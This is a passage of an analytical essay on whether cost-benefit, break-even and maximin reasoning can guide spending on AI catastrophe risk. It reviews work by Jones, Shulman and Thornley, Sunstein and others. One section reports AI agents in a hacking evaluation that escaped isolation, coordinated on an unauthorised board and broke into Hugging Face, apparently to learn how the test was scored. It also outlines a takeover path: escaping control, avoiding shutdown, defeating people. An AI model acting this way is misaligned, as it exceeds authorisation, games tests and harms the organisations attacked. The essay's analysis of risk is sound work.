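Someone who doubts the danger might say that the absence of any AI catastrophe is itself a statistic. Doctors have a simple rule for such cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, apply it to complications that a surgeon has not yet seen. If the chance of a complication is *p* in each operation, the chance of *n* operations without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

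(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 years without an event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the annual probability is about 3/30, or 10 per cent (9.5 per cent exactly). Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without an event. The students in the clicking experiment had much shorter records. In one problem, 18 of 25 never saw a prize that came up 10 per cent of the time, after a median of seven clicks on that button. Seven blanks in a row are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a probability of up to 35 per cent.

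The upper limit isn't an estimate of the risk. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that didn't appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 people reacts to a drug, the upper limit on the risk of a reaction is 1 per cent, even if the drug is harmless. Likewise, thirty years without the harm are compatible with any yearly risk from zero to 10 per cent.

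The record for natural disasters is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. The doctors' rule would put the yearly chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000. They apply a much stricter test, excluding only rates that would make the chance of surviving that long about one in a million or less, and still get a yearly limit of about 1 in 14,000.

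They also consider whether survival can count as evidence, since people who had died out couldn't examine the record. They argue that if extinction had been very likely, the few lineages that lasted long enough to study the question would typically have developed scientific ability unusually fast, and so would have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence against a very high extinction risk, unless scientific ability always takes a long, nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

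None of this helps with AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can assume that volcanoes were at least as dangerous to early humans as they are today, but they say they can give "no similar guarantee" for risks our ancestors did not face. The doctors' rule also needs comparable trials, so a surgeon can't count 30 knee operations as evidence about a new kind of heart surgery. In 1996 no AI system could break into a company's computers unaided, so no such break-in would have happened that year however dangerous later systems turned out to be. If only the past three years count as comparable, under the rule the risk could be as high as 63 per cent a year, so the record rules out almost nothing.

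Even the past three years may not be comparable with the next three. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe started at 0.1 per cent and doubled each year as systems became more capable. The chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe would be 97 per cent, yet the chance of a catastrophe in the following five would be 71 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real risk may be close to zero throughout. After five years without a catastrophe, an observer would have the same record in either case.

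### AI catastrophe as a vivid harm without a precedent

Most of Wiener's uncommon risks are hard to picture, but films and novels about hostile machines have made AI catastrophe easy to imagine. In an experiment Sunstein describes, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine having an illness that was spreading on campus. Students who read about easily imagined symptoms, such as aches and headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it than students who read about an inflamed liver and general disorientation. Fiction could similarly make AI catastrophe seem more likely, but mainly the kinds that make a good story. People could overestimate the risk of a robot army while ignoring a slow loss of human control over companies and governments, which is harder to film.

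In 2026, real incidents added to the fiction. In July, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were made by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and were taking part in a test of hacking ability. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

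METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly.

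These incidents are limited evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Engineers often estimate the likelihood of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have. To cause a catastrophe, AI agents would have to escape their developer's control, avoid being shut down, acquire some means of killing people on a large scale, and defeat the people trying to stop them. The July breach is evidence about escape. It also suggests that a developer can be slow to notice, since OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended. But the agents broke into a company's computers in pursuit of a test score, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they could have carried out the later steps.

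Agents have now escaped during tests, but no catastrophe has occurred. An analyst would also need to know how often agents took comparable tests without escaping, because the published reports describe the tests that went wrong. She also couldn't safely multiply the probabilities of steps such as escaping and hiding as if they were independent. A system skilled enough to escape is probably also better than average at hiding, so the result would be too low.

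People may react to incidents like these by fearing the wrong thing. Sunstein cites David Vogel's finding that mad cow disease and other food scandals, in which about a hundred people died, made Europeans more hostile to genetically modified food, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. An AI break-in could similarly lead someone to believe that extinction is imminent. Officials could also focus on preventing another break-in and overlook dangers that have not yet caused an incident, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

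They may also not react at all. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician and economist Andrew Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings to governments about new diseases. When COVID arrived, many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity. Governments can fail to prepare for a large disaster even after smaller ones of the same kind, and AI break-ins and AI catastrophe may not be the same kind of event.

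### Whether AI risk is overfeared or neglected

Fear of AI catastrophe has several features of an availability cascade. Films supply the images, each public warning makes the next one more believable, and people who doubt the danger may keep quiet to avoid looking careless about human survival. George Loewenstein and Jane Mather, whom Sunstein cites, found that in earlier panics, during the 1970s and 1980s, American concern about herpes and teenage suicide jumped without any matching change in the size of the problems.

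Loewenstein and Mather could compare public concern with the actual trend in a hazard, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. Calling fear of AI catastrophe an availability cascade describes how the belief spreads, and a true belief can spread the same way. Love Canal supports Kuran and Sunstein's argument only because they also claim, from evidence about the hazard, that people were more frightened than the danger warranted. Without such evidence, a critic has to show that the risk from AI is small before calling the fear a cascade counts against it.

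The claim that AI risk is neglected is better supported in one respect, because it doesn't depend only on what people feel. Leigh argues that companies and governments have too little reason to pay for safety. A country that reduces the risk of extinction protects everyone, so each government is tempted to leave the expense to others. Future generations have the most to lose but can't vote or buy insurance. A company keeps much of the profit from a more capable model, while the benefit of a safer one goes mostly to its rivals and the public. These incentives would produce too little protection even if everyone judged the risk correctly.

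However, the argument implies only that there will be less protection than is justified, not how much is justified. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, even a very small safety budget might be enough. Incentives also aren't the only influence on how much protection there is. Sunstein was puzzled that European governments were so willing to act on climate change when its worst harms were distant and hard to picture. He concluded that people weigh the cost of a measure to them as well as the vividness of the danger, so a harm that few people can picture can still get attention if prevention seems cheap.

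Opinion surveys can test part of this dispute, but asking people how worried they are isn't very informative. Someone who says she is worried about AI may be thinking of fraud or losing her job. Even when a survey asks about extinction, people's concern may have little to do with how likely they think it is. Rottenstreich and Hsee's subjects offered only a little more money to avoid a nearly certain electric shock than an unlikely one. A person who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 10 might both tick "very concerned". A better survey would ask people what they would give up to reduce the risk, have them rank it against pandemics and nuclear war, and put the same questions to experts.

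Wiener predicts that experts in such a survey would be more worried than the public. Leigh reports one estimate that fits, the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6 chance of human extinction from all causes over the coming century, and says that surveys of experts have produced similar numbers. But people who already fear extinction may be more likely to study it, and they read one another's work. Their high estimates could mean that they have noticed a danger the public overlooks, or that a cascade has spread among them.

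## The case for applying standard cost-benefit arithmetic to AI catastrophe

Some economists and philosophers think a government can act before anyone settles whether the experts' fears are accurate. They argue that if the chance of AI catastrophe is even about 1 per cent, the arithmetic regulators use for drinking water justifies spending far more on prevention than governments do now. On this view, people neglect the risk, and multiplying its probability by the size of the harm corrects for that.

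### Posner's precedent

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued for applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He considered asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a particle accelerator accident that destroys the Earth, but set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades away. According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner claimed that cost-benefit analysis is useful for such risks even when their probabilities are little better than speculation, and that it supports doing much more about them.

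At a talk reported by the magazine Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each death plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. He compared this with the $2 billion a year that the government was spending on research to prevent such an attack. According to a hostile essay in Mises Daily, his book put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which is less than his figure for the plague and comes to about $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive. A low figure is harmless if it still justifies action, but Posner evidently wasn't using the same value per life in both estimates. Parson found the case for more effort on each risk persuasive, but thought Posner had developed his general method thinly and applied it unevenly.

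The expected loss from the accelerator accident depends heavily on its probability. Physicists' upper limits on the yearly chance of the accident ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions. Multiplied by a loss of $600 trillion, the first limit gives an expected loss of up to $12 billion a year and the second up to $1,200. For asteroids, which astronomers can count, the estimates Parson cites differ only tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year.

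Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, warned against comparing the yearly cost of protection with the total loss from a disaster. The yearly cost should be compared with the loss expected in a year. The same applies to AI, where a disaster may happen once, at an unknown date.

### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the usual $10 million value of a statistical life, which makes removing a 1 per cent chance of death worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10,000,000). That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000, but it protects all of someone's remaining years, perhaps 40, so the spending can be spread out. If the danger falls within the next two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 or 6 per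 cent of GDP per person. The 1 per cent is an assumption, set below the median answer of 5 per cent or more in a survey of AI researchers.

Jones compares this with COVID. The United States lost about 4 per cent of GDP as people and governments limited activity to avoid a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of those at risk. He gives the comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount.

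The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, not the amount worth spending on it. Heart disease killed 738,000 Americans a year in the statistics Lichtenstein's team used. Preventing all those deaths would be worth $7.4 trillion a year at $10 million per death, but nobody proposes spending that much, because no programme could prevent them all.

Growiec and Prettner calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even using the low probability they attribute to the sceptical AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a risky future with one in which AI is certain to go well. The 10 per cent is therefore what people should pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which no available policy can guarantee.

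### Jones's model of what spending achieves

To get from the value of safety to a budget, Jones builds a model in which one person stands for society. For a period of ten years she divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of the period the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and if it doesn't, she enjoys the rest of her life. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it adds in expected life. Jones rearranges this condition as:

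share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 per cent rise in spending. Cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 years of average consumption for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 1.8 per cent.

Jones then replaces the 0.01 with a curve. In his baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP removes half of that half. If *z* is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

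0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*z*

In Jones's model, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table gives some of the cases in which Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, per cent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
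| The risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2 per cent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of a statistical life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between zero and 2 per cent and a share of that risk, from none to all, that spending could remove. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

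These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per death is worth about $33,000. Applying the same percentage to average consumption of $56,000 a year instead of GDP still gives a cost of about $88,000. In the baseline case, the first dollar buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less.

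The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as one period, so the income in the formula is ten years' income, but Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption. With both in ten-year units, the model's best level of spending falls to zero in the baseline case and is zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5 per cent. The random runs use the same formula, so the 8.1 per cent is presumably too high as well.

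This doesn't refute Jones's general argument. If the risk is 5 per cent and spending can remove half of it at the rate he assumes, the first dollar buys about $2 worth of safety. Spending is then worthwhile up to a total of about one year's GDP, ignoring the hardship of deep cuts in consumption. The case for spending also changes greatly if the first measures are much more effective than his curve implies.

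### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for using standard cost-benefit analysis to set spending on catastrophic risks. Their main calculation leaves out future generations. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because that would justify extreme sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in risk, and voters wouldn't accept them.

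Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they combine the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. From Toby Ord's estimates they derive a 17 per cent risk over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. Since at least 5 in 9 people would die, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

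They then list measures the United States could take, at a cost they put below $400 billion, and assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points:

330,000,000 people × 0.00055 = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7,000,000 = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

Most of these choices count against their conclusion. The $7 million per life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, 7 per cent is the highest discount rate in the federal guidance, and they assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. They estimate that about 80 per cent of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 per cent discount rate and a 0.5-point fall in risk, which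 they consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost.

However, their calculation mainly supports spending on pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. They don't say how much of the 0.1-point fall in risk comes from the AI measures. They add that the pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if they only made another COVID less likely, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. There is no similar historical record to justify spending on AI.

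To defend the 0.1 points, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds like this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the figure easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion, about 1.3 per cent of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk by only about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of what they assume. Some difference is reasonable, because they chose particular measures that they think governments have neglected, while Jones's curve describes spending on the scale of a whole economy. But the difference is large enough to determine whether spending $400 billion passes a cost-benefit test.

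The paper ends by returning to future generations, valuing them by what citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. If each American would give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. Posner and Sunstein suggested this approach for moral commitments. The amount depends on what voters care about, rather than on a philosopher's estimate of how many people might exist in the future.

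### Which input drives the answer

A simpler example makes it easier to see what matters. Suppose a programme lowers the risk of death for 330 million people by 0.1 percentage points:

330,000,000 × 0.001 = 330,000 expected lives

330,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Values tried | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $5 million to $15 million | $1.65 trillion to $4.95 trillion |
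| Share of people a catastrophe kills | 5 in 9 to everyone | $1.8 trillion to $3.3 trillion |
| Discount rate over ten years | 7 per cent to none | $1.7 trillion to $3.3 trillion |
| People counted | 330 million to 8 billion | $3.3 trillion to $80 trillion |
| Fall in the risk | 0.0001 to 0.5 points | $3.3 billion to $16.5 trillion |

The much-debated value of a life changes the result by a factor of three. Counting foreigners multiplies it by 24, though that row applies an American value to people who could not pay it. The assumed fall in risk changes the result by a factor of 5,000, and the factor could be larger because nothing in the record rules out a fall of 0.00001 points or zero.

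The cost of reducing the risk by a given amount is just as uncertain. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the annual cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 per cent between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the American lives saved are worth $330 billion at $10 million each. A year's spending would then return 300 times its cost at the low end of the range and less than a tenth of its cost at the high end.

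### Leigh's version for policymakers

Leigh brought this literature to a policy audience in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published. He accepts that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction the way an insurer can for house fires, but thinks that giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. He cites Jones's figure of more than 8 per cent of GDP as the baseline result, although it is the average of the random runs, and he doesn't examine how Jones reached it.

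Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. Discounting has little effect on Shulman and Thornley's analysis, where the benefits arrive within ten years, but it would remove most of the value of future generations from an analysis that counted them.

He wants governments to ask how each powerful new technology affects the chance that humanity survives, as they already ask how it affects jobs and growth. He also wants them to treat monitoring systems, safeguards and international agreements as a form of capital worth investing in. He proposes no budget, and an official could adopt this approach without believing any of Jones's percentages.

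### Objections to the arithmetic

One objection is that the $10 million value of a statistical life comes from choices about small personal risks. A worker who wants $1,000 more to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has not said what he would pay to prevent everyone's death. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual.

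This objection is partly about size, and that part is a reasonable criticism of Jones's $100,000. People can't keep paying at the same rate as a risk grows, because they run out of money. Shulman and Thornley's programme is closer to the evidence, since it lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year for ten years, which is smaller than many of the risks in wage studies. The objection is also about what extinction destroys besides lives. Most people care whether their children and their country outlast them, so leaving this out probably makes the total too low. Lashkari also notes that some catastrophes, such as a permanent concentration of political power, might kill nobody, and a value per death gives those no weight.

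He worries more about what the money would buy. In the pandemic, governments knew roughly what they were giving up by closing shops, but "investment in AI safety" is less clearly defined. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast companies develop AI, so an analyst can't easily price safety separately. Shulman and Thornley reply that more spending could easily be worthwhile, because the first projects in a neglected field are often the best ones, and they put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year when they wrote. Their argument is good support for spending a few billion dollars but weak support for spending a tenth of GDP.

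Governments also don't spend on other dangers at nearly the rate Jones suggests. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP, for a threat with more predictable probabilities. Defenders of the arithmetic can answer that low spending is the neglect they object to. But if the method also implies that governments badly underspend on many familiar risks, AI has to compete with them for the money. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, or about $80,000 a life counting everyone in the world. The best health charities in poor countries save a life for something like $5,000, a comparison that a domestic cost-benefit test doesn't make.

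The most difficult objection is that delaying AI could lead to deaths too. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 300,000 more deaths, almost as many as the 330,000 prevented in the example above. Jones studied this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he summarized in slides from August 2025. He supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how large a chance people should accept.

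The extinction risk people should accept from AI depends on how much extra income matters to those who are already well off. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the gains shrink faster than that, as Jones thinks plausible, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less, because rich people benefit more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. But if AI also halves death rates, even people in this second case should accept a risk of about 25 per cent, since dying of cancer and dying from AI are equally bad for them. Growiec and Prettner's model in *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the acceptable one-off risk at 0.28 per cent.

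Economists using standard methods have therefore reached limits more than a hundred times apart. Jones's later paper avoids the question by assuming that companies will develop AI and asking only how much to spend on making it safer. That works for safety research that doesn't slow development. An analysis of a rule that delays a model for a year must also count the cures lost to the delay as a cost, and the analyst has no record of those either.

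### Debiasing or a guess given precision

Cost-benefit arithmetic corrects probability neglect and scope insensitivity. An official who multiplies probabilities by deaths has to value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of AI catastrophe above a road scheme that saves fifty people, even if the figure used for the value of a life is wrong by a factor of three.

Cost-benefit arithmetic can't correct a mistaken estimate of how far a measure lowers the risk, and that is the input that matters most. Jones's summaries vary accordingly. His August 2025 slides give average spending of 8 per cent of GDP, but close by calling it "straightforward" to justify a third of 1 per cent, or $100 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the figure at 1 per cent or more, over $310 billion a year, and said he couldn't give the exact number but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending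 now".

The arithmetic can support only that last claim, provided that the first projects work at least moderately well. The 8.1 per cent figure is a guess, despite its precision. Averaging 10 million runs removes the effect of chance in the draws, but the result still depends on the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data on what AI safety spending achieves. An official considering a particular measure needs a different figure from his average, namely the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the measure's cost. Break-even analysis starts there.

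## The case for deciding without a probability: break-even analysis and maximin

In a break-even calculation, the analyst starts with what a measure costs and works out how much it would have to achieve. Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion research programme on AI safety, and an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion:

$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001

The programme pays for itself if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The analyst can work this out without knowing whether that probability is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. But someone still has to judge whether a reduction of that size is realistic, and there may be no good way to do so for a harm that has never happened.

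In his earlier work, Sunstein recommended calculation as a cure for panic. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he considers what regulators should do when they have no probability to use in the calculation, and he names AI as one such case. He says readers might take his closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

### Risk, bounded uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty

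In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Sunstein uses "risk" for cases where an analyst can name the outcomes and give each a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Under Knightian uncertainty she can name the outcomes but not their probabilities. Under bounded uncertainty she knows only that a probability lies within a range. If a chemical kills between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 of the 10 million people exposed to it, she can expect 250 to 500 deaths but has no reason to think one end of the range is more likely than the other.

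The boundaries between these categories are gradual. A probability between 1.99 and 2 per cent is practically a known risk, while one between 1 and 99 per cent is close to what Sunstein calls pure Knightian uncertainty. He sets aside ignorance, in which people don't know what kinds of harm to expect. Some dangers from AI may involve ignorance, and neither break-even analysis nor maximin helps with those, because both require a list of outcomes.

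Analysts may be unable to assign a probability because an event is new, because the parts of a system interact in unforeseeable ways, or because too many factors affect the result. All of these apply to AI to some degree. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and thinks nobody has a basis for choosing. People who derive probabilities from frequencies have no past cases to count, and he doubts that Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, have a better answer.

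The economist John Maynard Keynes, who drew a distinction similar to Knight's, listed the habits people fall back on in such cases. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust market prices to reflect what is coming, and copy other people. The first habit might lead someone to reason that AI won't do horrific harm because earlier technologies didn't. Keynes thought these habits ridiculous, and they resemble the errors that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to correct, since copying others is how an availability cascade spreads.

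Many economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, since people's choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about strangers and mysterious noises, but the dogs may have no idea of the odds. He gives the example of an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green, in an undisclosed proportion. A player may agree to a bet that wins her $1,000 for a blue ball and loses her $1,000 for a green one, but her agreement is no evidence of what is in the urn.

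This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the inferred probabilities are accurate. But officials still have to act on some probability. A government that accepts the $10 trillion figure and spends $10 billion on the research programme is acting as if it expects the probability to fall by at least 0.1 percentage points. If it refuses because of the cost, it is acting as if it expects a smaller reduction.

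Sunstein also concedes that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation. Agencies deal with food safety and air pollution repeatedly, so they have frequencies to work with. Even for a pandemic or climate change, he thinks a regulator might be able to say that the chance of a catastrophic outcome is between 2 and 30 per cent. He doesn't decide whether AI is an exception, and the answer affects how useful break-even analysis can be.

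### Break-even analysis when the range is known

In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Analysts can't attach a probability to any point in the range. The government should go ahead anyway, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In another example, a new technology, such as fracking or some use of AI, imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, so banning it would be a mistake.

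These are easy cases, because the whole range of benefits is above the cost and officials don't need to know anything about probabilities. Suppose instead that the cybersecurity rule's benefit is either $50 million or $5 billion. It then breaks even if the chance of the larger benefit is about 1 per cent:

0.99 × $50 million + 0.01 × $5 billion ≈ $100 million

Officials now have to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 per cent. That is easier than estimating it exactly, but it still means judging a probability that the analysts said they couldn't assign.

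A range for the risk of AI catastrophe has a similar use. Sunstein gives 1 to 5 per cent as an example of a range that regulators can manage. To lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the $10 billion programme has to remove a tenth of it if the risk is 1 per cent, but only a fiftieth if it is 5 per cent. The official still has to decide whether research could remove that much, and there is little evidence about what works. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, write that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against such harms "remains uncertain". To find the most promising measures, they ran a Delphi study with 24 experts based in the United States. In this method, experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in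 between. It can identify the measures that experts favour, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered independently.

The required fall in probability also depends on the size of the loss. The table shows the fall that would justify spending $10 billion.

| Loss from the event | Fall in probability needed |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
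| $3.3 quadrillion (330 million Americans at $10 million each) | 1 in 330,000 |
| $80 quadrillion (8 billion people at the same value) | 1 in 8 million |

If the loss is human extinction, almost any measure can appear to pass a break-even test. Nobody could tell a programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 8 million from one that achieves nothing, so an official could approve anything that comes with a story about how it might help. An expected-value estimate like Jones's involves guesswork, but it at least requires the analyst to state how much risk the money removes.

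### Where break-even analysis fails

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis can't solve the problem under pure Knightian uncertainty. In his example, a technology has $900 million in benefits, and analysts can't assign probabilities to a wide range of exceptionally serious harms. If the harm would cost $9 trillion, the technology is worth having as long as the chance of the harm is below 1 in 10,000. But officials have no reason to think the chance is above or below that figure.

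He also describes a harder case, in which the technology's costs could range from zero to $900 billion, or be as bad as human extinction, and its benefits could range from zero to $2 trillion. The break-even chance of extinction then depends on the chance of the large benefits, which is also unknown. Many people describe advanced AI in similar terms.

One proposal for deciding without known probabilities is to treat every outcome as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein reports some survey evidence that people follow this rule, but he considers it arbitrary. An analyst who lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives each a 50 per cent chance. If she divides "no catastrophe" into great wealth, modest gains and disappointment, the chance she assigns to catastrophe drops to 25 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

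Officials can also wait, since new information may turn an uncertainty into a measurable risk. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but warned that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that an agency without the data to make the decision probably can't calculate the cost of delay either. Waiting is also less attractive when officials might not get the missing evidence until the catastrophe happens. Accidents and tests may teach them a good deal about AI before a catastrophe, but, like the Hugging Face break-in, they may bear on only some of the steps that lead to one.

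### What an assessment of an AI rule can count

Break-even analysis is easier to use on a harm that has happened before. Suppose airport screening costs $500 million a year and a terrorist attack would cost $5 billion. The screening pays for itself if it prevents at least one attack every ten years, and an official can compare that figure with the number of past attacks and foiled plots. For AI catastrophe, she can calculate a similar figure but has no record to compare it with.

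RAND has nevertheless applied this kind of reasoning to AI, in an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Another study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, applies break-even analysis to a large public research budget. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), the study examines whether the spending could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Varying the assumptions is sensible, because a single break-even figure may not show how much the result depends on the size of the loss.

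An analyst can also guess less by starting with smaller harms. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that most discussion of AI concerns either extinction or abundance, although AI systems are already causing ordinary damage. AI agents have leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Jackson and David Frelinger had earlier used analogies with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars or more, all well short of a national catastrophe. Jackson argues that enough of these incidents could cancel the benefits of adopting AI. He expects them to continue because the sociologist Charles Perrow found that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, even with good safety devices.

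Preventing ordinary accidents could help justify the testing rule described earlier, under which developers would pay $2 billion a year for outside experts to test their models. To break even by preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe alone, the rule has to lower the catastrophe's yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points. If the tests also prevented $1.5 billion a year in ordinary accidents, only $500 million would be left to justify, and the required reduction would be 0.005 points. If they prevented $2 billion, the rule would break even without lowering the probability of catastrophe at all. Shulman and Thornley defended their pandemic measures in a similar way.

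The rule may also cost more than the testing bill. If testing delays useful models and the delay costs the public $20 billion a year, the rule has to lower the yearly probability by 0.22 points to break even, eleven times the reduction needed to cover testing alone. An agency that counted only the testing fees would set the threshold much too low. An analysis of a rule on advanced AI may leave out the largest costs as well as the largest benefits.

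The earlier example of a year's delay to advanced AI, which cost about 300,000 lives, makes the problem clearer. Compared with a catastrophe that kills all 330 million Americans, the delay is justified if it lowers the probability by about 0.09 points:

300,000 ÷ 330,000,000 ≈ 0.0009

The value of a statistical life doesn't affect this result, because there are lives on both sides. The result depends on whether AI would save those lives and whether a delay would make a catastrophe less likely, and an official could reasonably doubt both.

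### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

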